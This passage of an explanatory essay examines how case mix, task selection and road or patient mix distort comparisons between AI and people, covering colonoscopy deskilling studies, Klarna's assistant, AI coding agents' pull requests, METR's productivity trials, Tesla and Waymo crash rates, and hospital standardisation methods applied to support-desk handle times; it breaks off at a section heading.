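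In their reply to the letters in the journal, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and they called for rigorous trials. They did not discuss patient mix or workload in the reply, although they had listed both as possible confounders in the original paper.

### After the AI is taken away

Mori also took part in a later Norwegian trial, which found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

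| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced group, the odds of finding such a polyp were 7 percent lower after AI than before, with a margin of error from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. That rules out a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate for polyps of this size, but it doesn't show whether endoscopists had started to overlook smaller ones.

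Changes in who did the work explain most of the inexperienced group's apparent improvement and the part of it that seemed to last. Endoscopists with high detection rates performed a larger share of the examinations in the last phase, so the group's rate would have risen to 35.8 percent even if each endoscopist had kept the same rate as in the first phase. This change in the mix of workers affected the average much as a change in the mix of cases does. The last phase also came about 17 months after the first for this group, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling.

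The two studies may both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found better later results among endoscopists trained with AI than among those trained conventionally, though the study included only six people.

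### Data that could settle the dispute

The explanations for the Polish result predict different things, so better records could separate them:

| Measurement | Fewer patients with adenomas | Overworked endoscopists | Less careful searching after AI exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate in the same months at similar centres without AI | Falls | Falls if they were also busier | Unchanged |
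| Detection rate on busy days compared with quiet ones | The same | Lower | The same |
| Share of patients in whom a silent AI finds a polyp | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Share of those polyps that the endoscopist also finds | Unchanged | Falls | Falls |

The first comparison would be the easiest to make because the suspension of screening affected the whole country. The second would require each endoscopist's full daily schedule, including screening, and withdrawal times would show whether busy doctors were hurrying. If more than one explanation is true, the measurements would show how much each contributed.

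The last two rows rely on shadow labels, which the study lacks because the centres switched the AI off completely on AI-off days. They could have left it running, hidden its screen from the endoscopist, and recorded what it detected. For comparison, they would have needed to make the same recordings before the AI was introduced. Experts could then have reviewed the recordings to check which of the AI's detections were real and to look for polyps that both the AI and the endoscopist had missed.

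## Comparing AI with people who are given different work

Companies like to publish an AI's scores next to figures for people, even when the two cover different work.

### Klarna's two minutes

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced the first month's results for a customer service assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology. According to FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, customers resolved their errands in under 2 minutes, "compared to 11 mins previously". The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents.

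The 2 minutes covers the chats the assistant handled. The 11 minutes is presumably the average for all chats before its launch, including the third that people still handle. If so, the time saved depends on how long people used to spend on the chats the assistant now handles, which the published figures don't include. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that people still spend as long as before on the remaining third.

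| Assistant's chats, when people handled them | Remaining third | Average of all chats now |
|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | 11 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 23 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 29 minutes | 11 minutes |

In the first row, the assistant received a fair sample of chats and cut the overall average time by more than half. In the last row, it took only the quick chats and saved customers no time. The actual saving is probably somewhere in between.

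Judging by Klarna's other figures, the assistant's chats may have been short ones. If 700 agents each work 160 hours a month, they have about 2.9 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. At 11 minutes each, those conversations would take about 2,600 agents. Agents may handle several chats at once, as they do at Taobao, but the figures match only if they handle nearly four at a time.

The 11 minutes may also include waiting for an agent, since Klarna described the figure as the time to resolve an errand. Fortune (2024) described both figures as average conversation length, which is a different measure because a conversation can end without resolving anything.

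Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. But customers could still choose a live agent, according to Direct Selling News, so those who disliked bots could avoid rating one. Klarna claimed a 25 percent drop in repeat inquiries as well. If that figure covers all customers, it is stronger evidence, because moving cases between the assistant and the agents could not have caused the drop.

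Later in 2024, Klarna's chief executive discussed the assistant on a Sequoia Capital podcast episode, *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, whose title repeats the claim about 700 representatives. To support the claim about time, Klarna would need to publish how long human agents and the assistant each take on each type of request.

### Code changes that AI agents propose

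Open-source software projects leave better records, because anyone can see what contributors proposed and what happened to it. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a project's code, which the people who run the project merge or turn down. The AIDev dataset collects pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub from five AI agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) and from people. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) describes a common way to count them, in which merged requests are accepted, those closed without merging are rejected, and those still open are left out.

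*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 11,048 pull requests in AIDev projects with at least 500 stars, a rough sign of popularity. The projects merged 6,774 of them, or 61 percent. The researchers then dropped 1,249 requests on which no person had commented. The acceptance rate for the rest could be from 56 to 69 percent, depending on how many of the dropped requests the projects had merged.

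The type of task makes a larger difference. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports these acceptance rates:

| Type of task | Agents' requests accepted |
|---|---|
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Performance improvements | 55.4% |

In the same study, projects accepted 77.9 percent of Codex's requests and 68.0 percent of Copilot's. A difference in tasks could produce a gap of that size. Suppose two equally good agents have the acceptance rates above, but one gets 80 percent documentation and 20 percent features, while the other gets the reverse. The first would have 78.9 percent of its requests accepted and the second 69.3 percent.

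The mix of tasks doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found Codex ahead on most types of task, with an overall average of 83 percent against Copilot's 45. At the rates above, the mix of tasks could explain at most 29 points of that 38-point gap, and only if Codex did nothing but chores and Copilot did nothing but performance work.

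Copilot's success rate differs surprisingly between the two studies, at 68 percent in the first and 45 percent in the second. Counting open requests as failures would lower Copilot's rate, but it would also lower Codex's rate, which is higher in the second study. The studies probably also used different projects or averaged over tasks differently.

Splitting by task matters more for some projects than others. *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026) found that acceptance in Android projects was 100 percent for localisation (adapting an app to a language or region), 75 percent for fixes and significantly lower for new features. In iOS projects, acceptance hardly varied by task.

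Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, even within one type of task. Projects may check documentation less strictly than code. Copilot's pull requests received an average of 4.9 reviews each, compared with 1.4 for Codex's. This could be because Copilot had harder tasks, worked on stricter projects or wrote worse code.

Studies comparing AI agents with human programmers find that people's pull requests are accepted more often. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects accepted 83.8 percent of agents' requests and 91.0 percent of people's. Both groups mostly fixed bugs and added features, so broad task type is unlikely to explain the gap. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a review of this research, describes the same pattern among requests to the same popular projects. For Claude Code, the pattern holds even when the human requests come from the same authors and projects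 as the agent's.

But developers still decide which tasks to give an agent. If they give it the tasks they expect to go well, the gap would be wider on the same tasks. It could be narrower if they use agents for experiments that nobody intends to merge. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* attributes 5.4 percent of agents' rejections to submissions made only for verification, which is too few to explain a gap of 7 points.

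### Developers who won't work without AI

The choice of tasks also biased METR's experiment, even though METR decided at random which tasks developers could use AI for. Many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made AI look less useful than it was.

In its first study, in early 2025, METR found that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent. The second study began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI (from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4 percent less time (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

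An experiment can assign tasks at random perfectly and still miss most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save 5 percent of the time on 70 of them and 60 percent on the other 30, or 21.5 percent overall. If the developer leaves those 30 out of the experiment for fear of having to do them by hand, the experiment finds a saving of 5 percent. That figure is correct for the tasks the developer submitted, but not for the developer's work as a whole.

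Selection also took place before and after developers submitted their tasks. Some people declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR believes they included those who expected the most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people decline. Some participants were less likely to finish a task if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the longest ones, the average time without AI would be too low. Unlike selection before the random assignment, this problem makes the two groups of tasks different, so it undermines the random comparison.

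Some other problems could bias the results, but it is unclear in which direction. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to report how long each task took, and some produced work of different quality with AI than without it.

Looking only at the tasks that people choose to do with AI could exaggerate its value. Some developers told METR that they attempted different kinds of tasks when they had AI agents, to use the agents' strengths. If an agent takes 2 hours to do a job that would have taken a person 20, but nobody would have bothered to do it without the agent, the benefit is worth less than 18 hours of work.

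*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, gives some idea of how much selection could matter. The overall speedup in METR's data was about 6 percent. Adjusting for differences between tasks and developers raised it to 20 percent. The adjustment used deliberately high values to explore the possible effects of selection, so the 20 percent isn't a best guess.

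### Driver assistance on the safest roads

A crash rate per mile counts all miles alike, but people mostly use driver assistance on freeways, which usually have fewer crashes per mile than ordinary streets.

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly crash rates for cars with Autopilot on and for cars driven with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined the reports up to March 2021. On average, cars with Autopilot on crashed 43 percent less often per mile than cars with only active safety features.

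Goodall estimated the mix of roads from a study that tracked 25 Teslas. Roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, which Goodall treated as freeways, accounted for 93 percent of the miles driven with Autopilot and 30 percent of the miles driven without it. Goodall took crash rates from recordings of about 3,500 US drivers in their own cars, who had 386 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads. With these figures, Teslas would appear to crash 37 percent less often with Autopilot even if it had no effect on safety.

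To correct for this, Goodall assumed that the ratio of 2.01 also applied to Teslas. If Autopilot's crash rate on freeways is *r*, its overall rate is 0.93*r* + 0.07 × 2.01*r*, or 1.07*r*. In the first quarter of 2021 the overall rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles, so *r* was 22.3. The last row below combines each pair of rates in the national proportions, with 28 percent of miles on freeways.

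| Crashes per 100 million miles, early 2021 | Autopilot | Active safety features only |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 23.9 | 48.8 |
| Implied rate on freeways | 22.3 | 28.6 |
| Implied rate on other roads | 44.9 | 57.5 |
| With the national mix of roads | 38.6 | 49.5 |

Over all 11 quarters, the adjustment reduced Autopilot's average advantage from 43 percent to 10 percent. In two of the quarters, the adjusted crash rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

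Goodall also adjusted for age. Drivers under 25 crash the most, but they made up only 0.7 percent of Tesla owners in a survey, compared with 12 percent of US drivers. Adjusting to the national age mix raised the Tesla crash rate by about 11 percent. The adjustment matters for comparing Teslas with other cars, but it doesn't change Autopilot's 10 percent advantage, because it raises the rates with and without Autopilot by the same proportion.

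The 10 percent depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deploys, while Goodall's ratio of 2.01 comes from a broader category that seemed the closest match. If only the severe crashes in that category were counted, the ratio would be 1.83 and Autopilot's advantage about 15 percent. If only airbag deployments were counted, the crash rate would be slightly higher on freeways than elsewhere (29 against 26 per 100 million miles), and road type would explain none of the 43 percent. But the recordings contain only about nine airbag crashes, far too few to rely on.

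Autopilot's miles may also be easier than other miles on the same freeway. Drivers often switch it off to change lanes or prepare to exit, when crashes are more likely. Tesla attributes a crash to Autopilot if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, but this includes only some of the crashes that happen after drivers switch it off.

### Waymo and the places it drives

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a human driver, so nobody on board takes over for the difficult parts of a trip. But the company chooses where to offer the service, and passengers choose when to use it.

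*Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), a study by Waymo researchers, adjusts the human crash rate to match where Waymo's cars drive. It divides each county into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and weights the human rate in each cell by Waymo's miles there, a form of direct standardisation. In San Francisco, this raised the human benchmark from 5.86 to 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles, because Waymo's cars did a larger share of their driving than other cars did in the parts of the city where people crash most.

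Adjusting for place therefore makes Waymo look safer, whereas adjusting for road type made Autopilot look less safe. The adjustment would not have helped Waymo at first, because it drove most of its first 100,000 San Francisco miles in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes. A citywide benchmark would have slightly overstated Waymo's safety in early 2023 and understated it a year later, even if its cars drove the same way throughout.

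Chen and colleagues examined time of day separately. In San Francisco, 40.5 percent of Waymo's miles fell between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1 percent of human miles. Adjusting the human benchmark to match Waymo's hours raised it by 7 percent for police-reported crashes and 16 percent for crashes with an airbag deployment. It lowered the benchmark by 2 percent for fatal crashes, though that figure has a wide margin of error. Waymo's published results adjust for location but not for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

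Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. Fatal crashes are too rare for a separate comparison. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

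| Area | Waymo's miles to June 2026 | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human benchmark | Difference, Waymo's figures | Difference in police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
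| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | – |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but 54 percent of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts, so the overall result depends heavily on that city. Without San Francisco, the reduction would be 73 percent.

The two sets of results also disagree most about San Francisco, apart from Austin, where IIHS had little data. They measure different crashes over different periods, and California's police records may also be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues note that some of the state's police agencies pass on few or none of their reports of crashes without injuries, which would make human drivers look safer than they are in an all-crash comparison. That can't be the whole explanation, because the results disagree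 less about Los Angeles, which is also in California. For injury crashes, IIHS found an overall reduction of 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's 82.

### Objections to the driverless results

Waymo must report even minor crashes to the federal government, while human drivers leave many of theirs unreported. Waymo therefore raises the human benchmark for injury crashes, assuming that 32 percent are never reported to the police. The true share may differ between cities, but the result doesn't depend much on it. Without the correction, Waymo would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

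IIHS researchers took a different approach to the same problem in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read the narratives of the automated cars' crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22 percent of them. This judgement is partly subjective, and the researchers consider the method unsustainable as the number of crashes grows.

Driverless cars can also crash with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52 percent of driverless cars that crashed were empty. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes that Jang compared and 66 percent of the crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the injury rate was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity.

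But they probably don't account for most of Waymo's lower rate of injury crashes. If that rate rose in the same proportion, from 28 to 44, it would still be about 72 percent below the human benchmark. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and it reports 82 percent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle.

Towing is a less reliable sign of severity, because fleet operators tow any automated car that can't resume driving itself, even after a light knock. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did, but this doesn't mean that automated cars suffer more damage.

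A more basic objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls being safer than humans "better than nothing" but not good enough. Waymo replies that it is measuring the change from current conditions, so the average driver is the right comparison. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90 percent fewer than recent models. The comparison with recent models answers the objection about old cars but doesn't remove bad drivers from the benchmark.

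The results apply only to Waymo. Other companies have to report crashes but not miles, and Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues knew of no other operator that had published both in usable form (*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*). If companies with good records are more willing to publish them, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is.

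### Work that both sides could have received

A comparison between AI and people is valid only for work that either could have received. Weighting can make the two mixes match, but it can't show how an AI performs on work that it never gets. In Goodall's figures for early 2021, ordinary roads contribute 84 percent of Autopilot's adjusted crash rate, although Autopilot drove only 7 percent of its miles there. That 84 percent comes almost entirely from the assumption that ordinary roads are twice as risky as freeways for Autopilot too. If Tesla published its crashes by type of road, researchers could compare Autopilot with people on freeways alone and drop the assumption.

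Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles, and covers cities with almost no snow. We can therefore infer little from the 82 percent reduction about how Waymo would do on a freeway or in a northern winter. A human benchmark now exists at least for freeways, for which Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) calculated separate crash rates. Waymo's cars can also request information from a remote worker in unusual situations, so their record reflects the AI's performance with this help.

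The range of work that both sides could do may also shrink over time. METR's estimates apply to tasks that developers are willing to do with or without AI. If developers become unwilling to do most of their work without AI, even a fair experiment of this kind could cover very little of it.

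## Adjusting for case mix with the methods used for hospitals

Hospitals treat different patients, so researchers comparing their death rates usually adjust for this in one of two ways. *Direct standardisation* applies each hospital's own rates to a common mix of cases, as Waymo's benchmark did with human crash rates. *Indirect standardisation* divides a hospital's total deaths by the number expected if its own patients had died at reference rates. Both methods also work for handle times.

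Write *mᵢ* for the staff's mean handle time in stratum *i*, *nᵢ* for the number of contacts they handled there, *wᵢ* for the stratum's share of the common mix, and *rᵢ* for its reference handle time. The two measures are

direct mean: Σ *wᵢmᵢ*

indirect ratio: Σ *nᵢmᵢ* / Σ *nᵢrᵢ*

At the support desk, the AI left the staff with 100 routine contacts and 400 complex ones, and they then cut the complex ones from 12 minutes to 10.8. Their unadjusted mean still rose from 7.2 minutes to 9.44. If the old mix is the common mix and the old handle times are the reference, both methods reveal the improvement:

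| Method | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10.8 = 6.72 minutes, against 7.2 | 6.7% lower |
| Indirect | 4,720 minutes spent, against 5,200 expected (ratio 0.908) | 9.2% lower |

Both percentages are correct. The staff took as long as before on routine contacts and 10 percent less time on complex ones. Each method averages those two changes, weighted by the time each type of contact would take at the old speeds. Complex contacts took up 67 percent of the time in the old mix and would take up 92 percent in the new one, so the average falls are 6.7 and 9.2 percent. If the staff had taken 10 percent less time on both types, both methods would show a fall of 10 percent.

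A manager planning next month's staffing needs the indirect figure, because it describes the contacts staff now handle. The direct figure is better for comparing several teams, since it gives them all the same weights.

### Two indirect ratios with different weights

Indirect ratios look easy to compare, because 1 always means "as expected". But each ratio uses its own team's mix as the weights. Suppose the company has two teams, and measures both against the old handle times of 4 and 12 minutes:

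| Team | Routine contact | Complex contact | Share complex | Indirect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4.0 min | 10.8 min | 40% | 0.933 |
| South | 4.1 min | 11.0 min | 80% | 0.925 |

The South team is slower at both types of contact but has the better ratio, because it handles mostly complex contacts, the type on which both teams beat the old times. Direct standardisation on the old mix ranks the teams correctly, with 6.72 minutes for North and 6.86 for South.

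Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021) proved in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* that a hospital can have lower death rates than another for every group of patients and still get the worse standardized mortality ratio. They quote the statistician Udny Yule's 1934 warning that the indirect method is "only safe for the comparison of single pairs of populations". The problem doesn't arise when each hospital's rates differ from the reference rates by the same proportion in every group, because the weights given to the groups then make no difference.

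The support desk's ratio of 0.908 is safe in Yule's sense because it compares one team with its own earlier speeds, but it isn't safe to compare a series of such ratios with each other. If the AI takes the last 100 routine contacts next year and the staff's speeds don't change, the ratio will still fall to 0.90, and the staff will seem to have become faster again.

### Risk models and death rates

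A desk with two types of contact needs only a small table. Hospitals have to allow for each patient's diagnosis, age, other illnesses and more, and the combinations run into the thousands. Researchers therefore estimate each patient's risk with a model, usually a *logistic regression*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the patient's probability of dying, the *x*s are the patient's characteristics, and the *b*s are numbers chosen to fit the model to the records of many hospitals. Adding up *p* over one hospital's patients gives its expected number of deaths. The *standardised mortality ratio*, or SMR, is the observed number divided by the expected number, usually multiplied by 100. A hospital with 120 deaths where the model predicts 100 has an SMR of 120.

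A company could similarly predict minutes from the product, the customer's language and the length of the first message. It should fit the model to contacts from before it deployed the AI, because refitting the model every year would hide a slowdown, just as resetting the baseline would.

The SMR is an indirect ratio, so it has the weakness that Yule described. Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, give an extreme example with two invented hospitals of 5,000 patients each. Any given patient would be equally safe in either, because in both, 3 percent of urgent patients and 4 percent of the others die. The national figures are 6 and 2 percent. Hospital A, where a fifth of patients are urgent, has 190 deaths against 140 expected, an SMR of 136. Hospital B, where four fifths are urgent, has 160 deaths against 260 expected, an SMR of just under 62.

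Real hospitals usually differ much less than this. Pouw and colleagues recalculated the 2009 SMRs of 61 Dutch hospitals as if each had the average share of urgent patients. No SMR changed by more than 5.5 percent, and no hospital changed category (better than expected, worse than expected or neither). When they did the same for *comorbidity*, the other illnesses that patients have, most hospitals moved little, but one went from an SMR of 95 to 123 and fell from 23rd place to 57th. Comparisons over time were not always reliable either. One hospital's SMR for 2009 would have been 79 instead of 97 if its patients had had the same mix of comorbidity as over the previous few years combined.

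The bias grows when institutions do different work. Evans, Seaton and Manktelow (2013), in *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios*, studied 7,243 very premature babies in 11 British neonatal units, three of which provided the most intensive care. They took one unit's death rate at each level of risk, applied it to the babies in another unit, and compared the two units' SMRs. Since the rates were identical, the SMRs should have been equal. The ratio of one SMR to the other ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 among the three most intensive units, and from 0.79 to 1.68 across all 11. The highest ratios came from applying the rates of a unit with only 11 deaths, so they may exaggerate the problem. Support teams that have given very different shares of their work to an AI probably resemble the full set of neonatal units more than the three similar ones.

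### When people no longer see a type of case

Direct standardisation avoids this bias, but it needs a rate for every stratum. If the AI takes all 600 routine contacts, nobody knows how long the staff would now take over one. Suppose they still handle the 400 complex contacts in 10.8 minutes each. The result then depends on what the analyst does about the gap:

| Treatment of the missing stratum | Staff now | Before | Apparent change |
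|---|---|---|---|
| Skip it and keep the weight of 0.4 for complex contacts | 4.32 min | 7.2 min | 40% faster |
| Raise the weight for complex contacts to 1 | 10.8 min | 7.2 min | 50% slower |
| Compare complex contacts only | 10.8 min | 12 min | 10% faster |

Only the last row is a fair comparison, and it covers only the work the staff still do. The indirect method gives the same result (4,320 minutes against 4,800 expected) without special treatment. But neither figure is evidence about routine contacts, where any deskilling should appear first.

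An almost empty stratum is nearly as bad as an empty one. If the staff still handle five routine contacts a month, and one of them takes 24 minutes instead of 4, the direct mean rises by 2.4 minutes, because those five contacts get 60 percent of the weight. The indirect ratio rises by only about 0.4 percent. This difference is a large part of why hospital statistics mostly use the indirect method, despite its faults.

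*Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) uses an invented example to show how serious the gaps can be. A hospital that admits no children has death rates 20 percent higher than another hospital's for both adults and the elderly. Children make up a quarter of the national mix, so the first hospital's weights add up to only 0.75, and it appears to be 20 percent better than the second. Rescaling its weights to add up to 1 makes it look 7 percent worse, still far less than the actual 20 percent.

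An analysis of about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals in 2007–08 used a model with more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics. Every hospital lacked patients in some combinations. The weights did not add up to 1 for any hospital, and their sum was often less than 0.8.

Their remedy is to group patients by predicted risk instead of by characteristics. A model fitted to data from all the hospitals predicts each patient's risk of death. The researchers divide the patients into bands of similar risk, with roughly the same number of deaths in each, and calculate every hospital's death rate in each band. They then average each hospital's rates, weighting each band by its share of all patients. A hospital with no men in their early sixties with pneumonia will still have other patients at the same risk, so it will have a death rate for that band.

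Two of the eight worst hospitals under ordinary direct standardisation, with rescaled weights, were not among the worst 40 under the new method. The new results were very close to the SMRs, probably because these hospitals had fairly similar patients. Using ten bands gave almost exactly the same hospital rankings as using 25. The method is only approximate, since patients in a band don't all have the same risk. Nicholl and colleagues think the choice of risk model probably matters more than the choice of standardisation method.

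Grouping contacts by predicted length could also help with staff after AI triage if the AI takes a scattered selection of topics, because other contacts of similar predicted length would remain. If the AI takes everything easy, it empties the lowest bands as well, and the gap returns. Collecting another year of data fills gaps that arose by chance, but not this one, because the company no longer sends people that work.

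### Hard cases under the same label

These methods all assume that cases in the same stratum differ only by chance. But when the support desk's AI took 100 of the shorter complex contacts as well as its 500 routine ones, the staff's mean time on contacts labeled "complex" rose from 12 minutes to 13.3, even though no one worked more slowly.

Adjustment doesn't remove this rise, because it occurs within a single label. The direct mean becomes 7.73 minutes, 7 percent more than before, and the indirect ratio becomes 1.10. If the staff had also become 10 percent faster at every complex contact, their mean for that label would be exactly 12 minutes. Both methods would then show no change, and the company would miss the improvement.

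This kind of hidden difficulty is likely wherever an AI tries cases first, because it finishes the simpler cases under each label and passes on the rest, as it seems to have done at Taobao. Finer labels and better statistical models can adjust only for difficulty that somebody has recorded.

England's official indicator of hospital deaths, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), has a related problem. It is the same kind of ratio as the SMR, and its model adjusts for diagnosis, age, sex, comorbidity and whether the admission was an emergency. It uses the records of admitted patients, but some NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, use a different data set to record emergency patients whom they treat and send home the same day, so the SHMI leaves those patients out. According to NHS England's *Reporting same day emergency care activity in the admitted patient care*, a change in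 how a trust submits these records could affect its SHMI value, and a small number of trusts may move to a different band.

Patients who can go home the same day are presumably less ill than others with the same diagnosis and age. If so, a trust that leaves them out will tend to look worse than one that includes them, even after adjustment. NHS England has told all trusts to record these patients as admissions by April 2027. After a trust switches, its score will typically take 12 months to become directly comparable with the others.

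### The constant risk fallacy

Adjustment can also create a difference where there was none. This happens when the same label goes with different risks in different places, but the analyst assumes the risk is the same everywhere. Jon Nicholl, the lead author of the study of 146 hospitals, named this mistake the *constant risk fallacy*.

*Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* (Mohammed, Rudge and colleagues, 2013) illustrates how inconsistent diagnoses can distort case-mix adjustment. In its example, two identical unconscious stroke patients receive different diagnoses, one of stroke and the other of syncope (fainting). If a hospital often records strokes as syncope, the model predicts few deaths among those patients, which makes the hospital look dangerous. In that case, its unadjusted death rate would be a fairer guide.

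Even the meaning of "admission" can vary in this way. In *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients*, van den Bosch, Kelder and Wagner (2011) linked records of 418,566 admissions at six Dutch hospitals over five years. One hospital readmitted its patients twice as often as two of the others and had the lowest SMR, 65. The SMR was 127 among patients with a single admission and fell steadily with the number of admissions, to 35 among those with more than 20. They conclude that hospitals with many frequently admitted patients get SMRs that are too low.

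Part of that pattern is unavoidable, because a patient must survive 19 admissions to have a twentieth. When the researchers instead grouped all first admissions together, all second admissions together and so on, the SMRs stayed between 90 and 99. The fall from 127 to 35 therefore exaggerates how much readmissions distort comparisons between hospitals. A support desk could still have this problem if its AI closes a chat after every answer. One customer's issue might then count as three contacts, each with its own expected handle time, and the staff would seem to work very fast.

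Labels written by an AI are especially open to the fallacy. Suppose two sites each receive 100 routine and 400 complex contacts, and staff at both sites take 4 minutes on a routine contact and 12 on a complex one. Site A labels contacts in the old way. At Site B, an AI labels each contact before passing it on, and it labels half of the routine contacts complex because it couldn't resolve them.

| | Site A | Site B |
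|---|---|---|
| Contacts with the label "routine" | 100, averaging 4 min | 50, averaging 4 min |
| Contacts with the label "complex" | 400, averaging 12 min | 450, averaging 11.1 min |
| Minutes expected at the old handle times | 5,200 | 5,600 |
| Minutes spent | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Indirect ratio | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Before adjustment, both sites average 10.4 minutes, which correctly shows no difference, but adjustment makes Site B's staff appear 7 percent faster. If the AI instead labelled 100 of the complex contacts routine and left the other labels unchanged, the ratio would be 1.18 and the staff would appear 18 percent slower.

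An AI's difficulty labels can change as soon as the company installs a new version, whereas a hospital's coding habits may take years to change. Incentives may also distort the labels. Mohammed and colleagues note that some hospitals have gamed their coding to lower their published mortality ratio. A vendor whose AI labels the difficulty of its own cases could make its results look better by labelling those cases as harder, even without meaning to.

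The simplest protection is to run one fixed version of the labelling system over the customers' first messages from both sites or both periods. The labels may still be wrong, but in the same way on both sides. PRAIM's weighting could rely on an AI's tags because the same AI had scored both groups' mammograms.

Another approach is to adjust for what staff measure instead of what they judge. Mohammed and colleagues predicted deaths among 23,248 emergency patients at a hospital in the English Midlands from their age, blood tests and vital signs such as heart rate. Their model sorted patients into 17 groups, with death rates from 0.2 to 60 percent. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the one who died about 85 percent of the time. A patient's blood results should not depend on what the hospital calls the illness. But about 30 percent of emergency patients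 lacked a full set of measurements, so the model can't be used to judge their care. A support desk could likewise adjust for the length of a customer's first message or the number of products on the account, though these may predict handle time less well than a good label would.

Mohammed and colleagues also warn against a *case-mix adjustment fallacy*, the assumption that any difference remaining after adjustment must reflect the quality of care. It may instead reflect hidden differences in difficulty or inconsistent labels. England's experience with private surgical centres shows how hard it can be to distinguish these causes.

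### England's treatment centres

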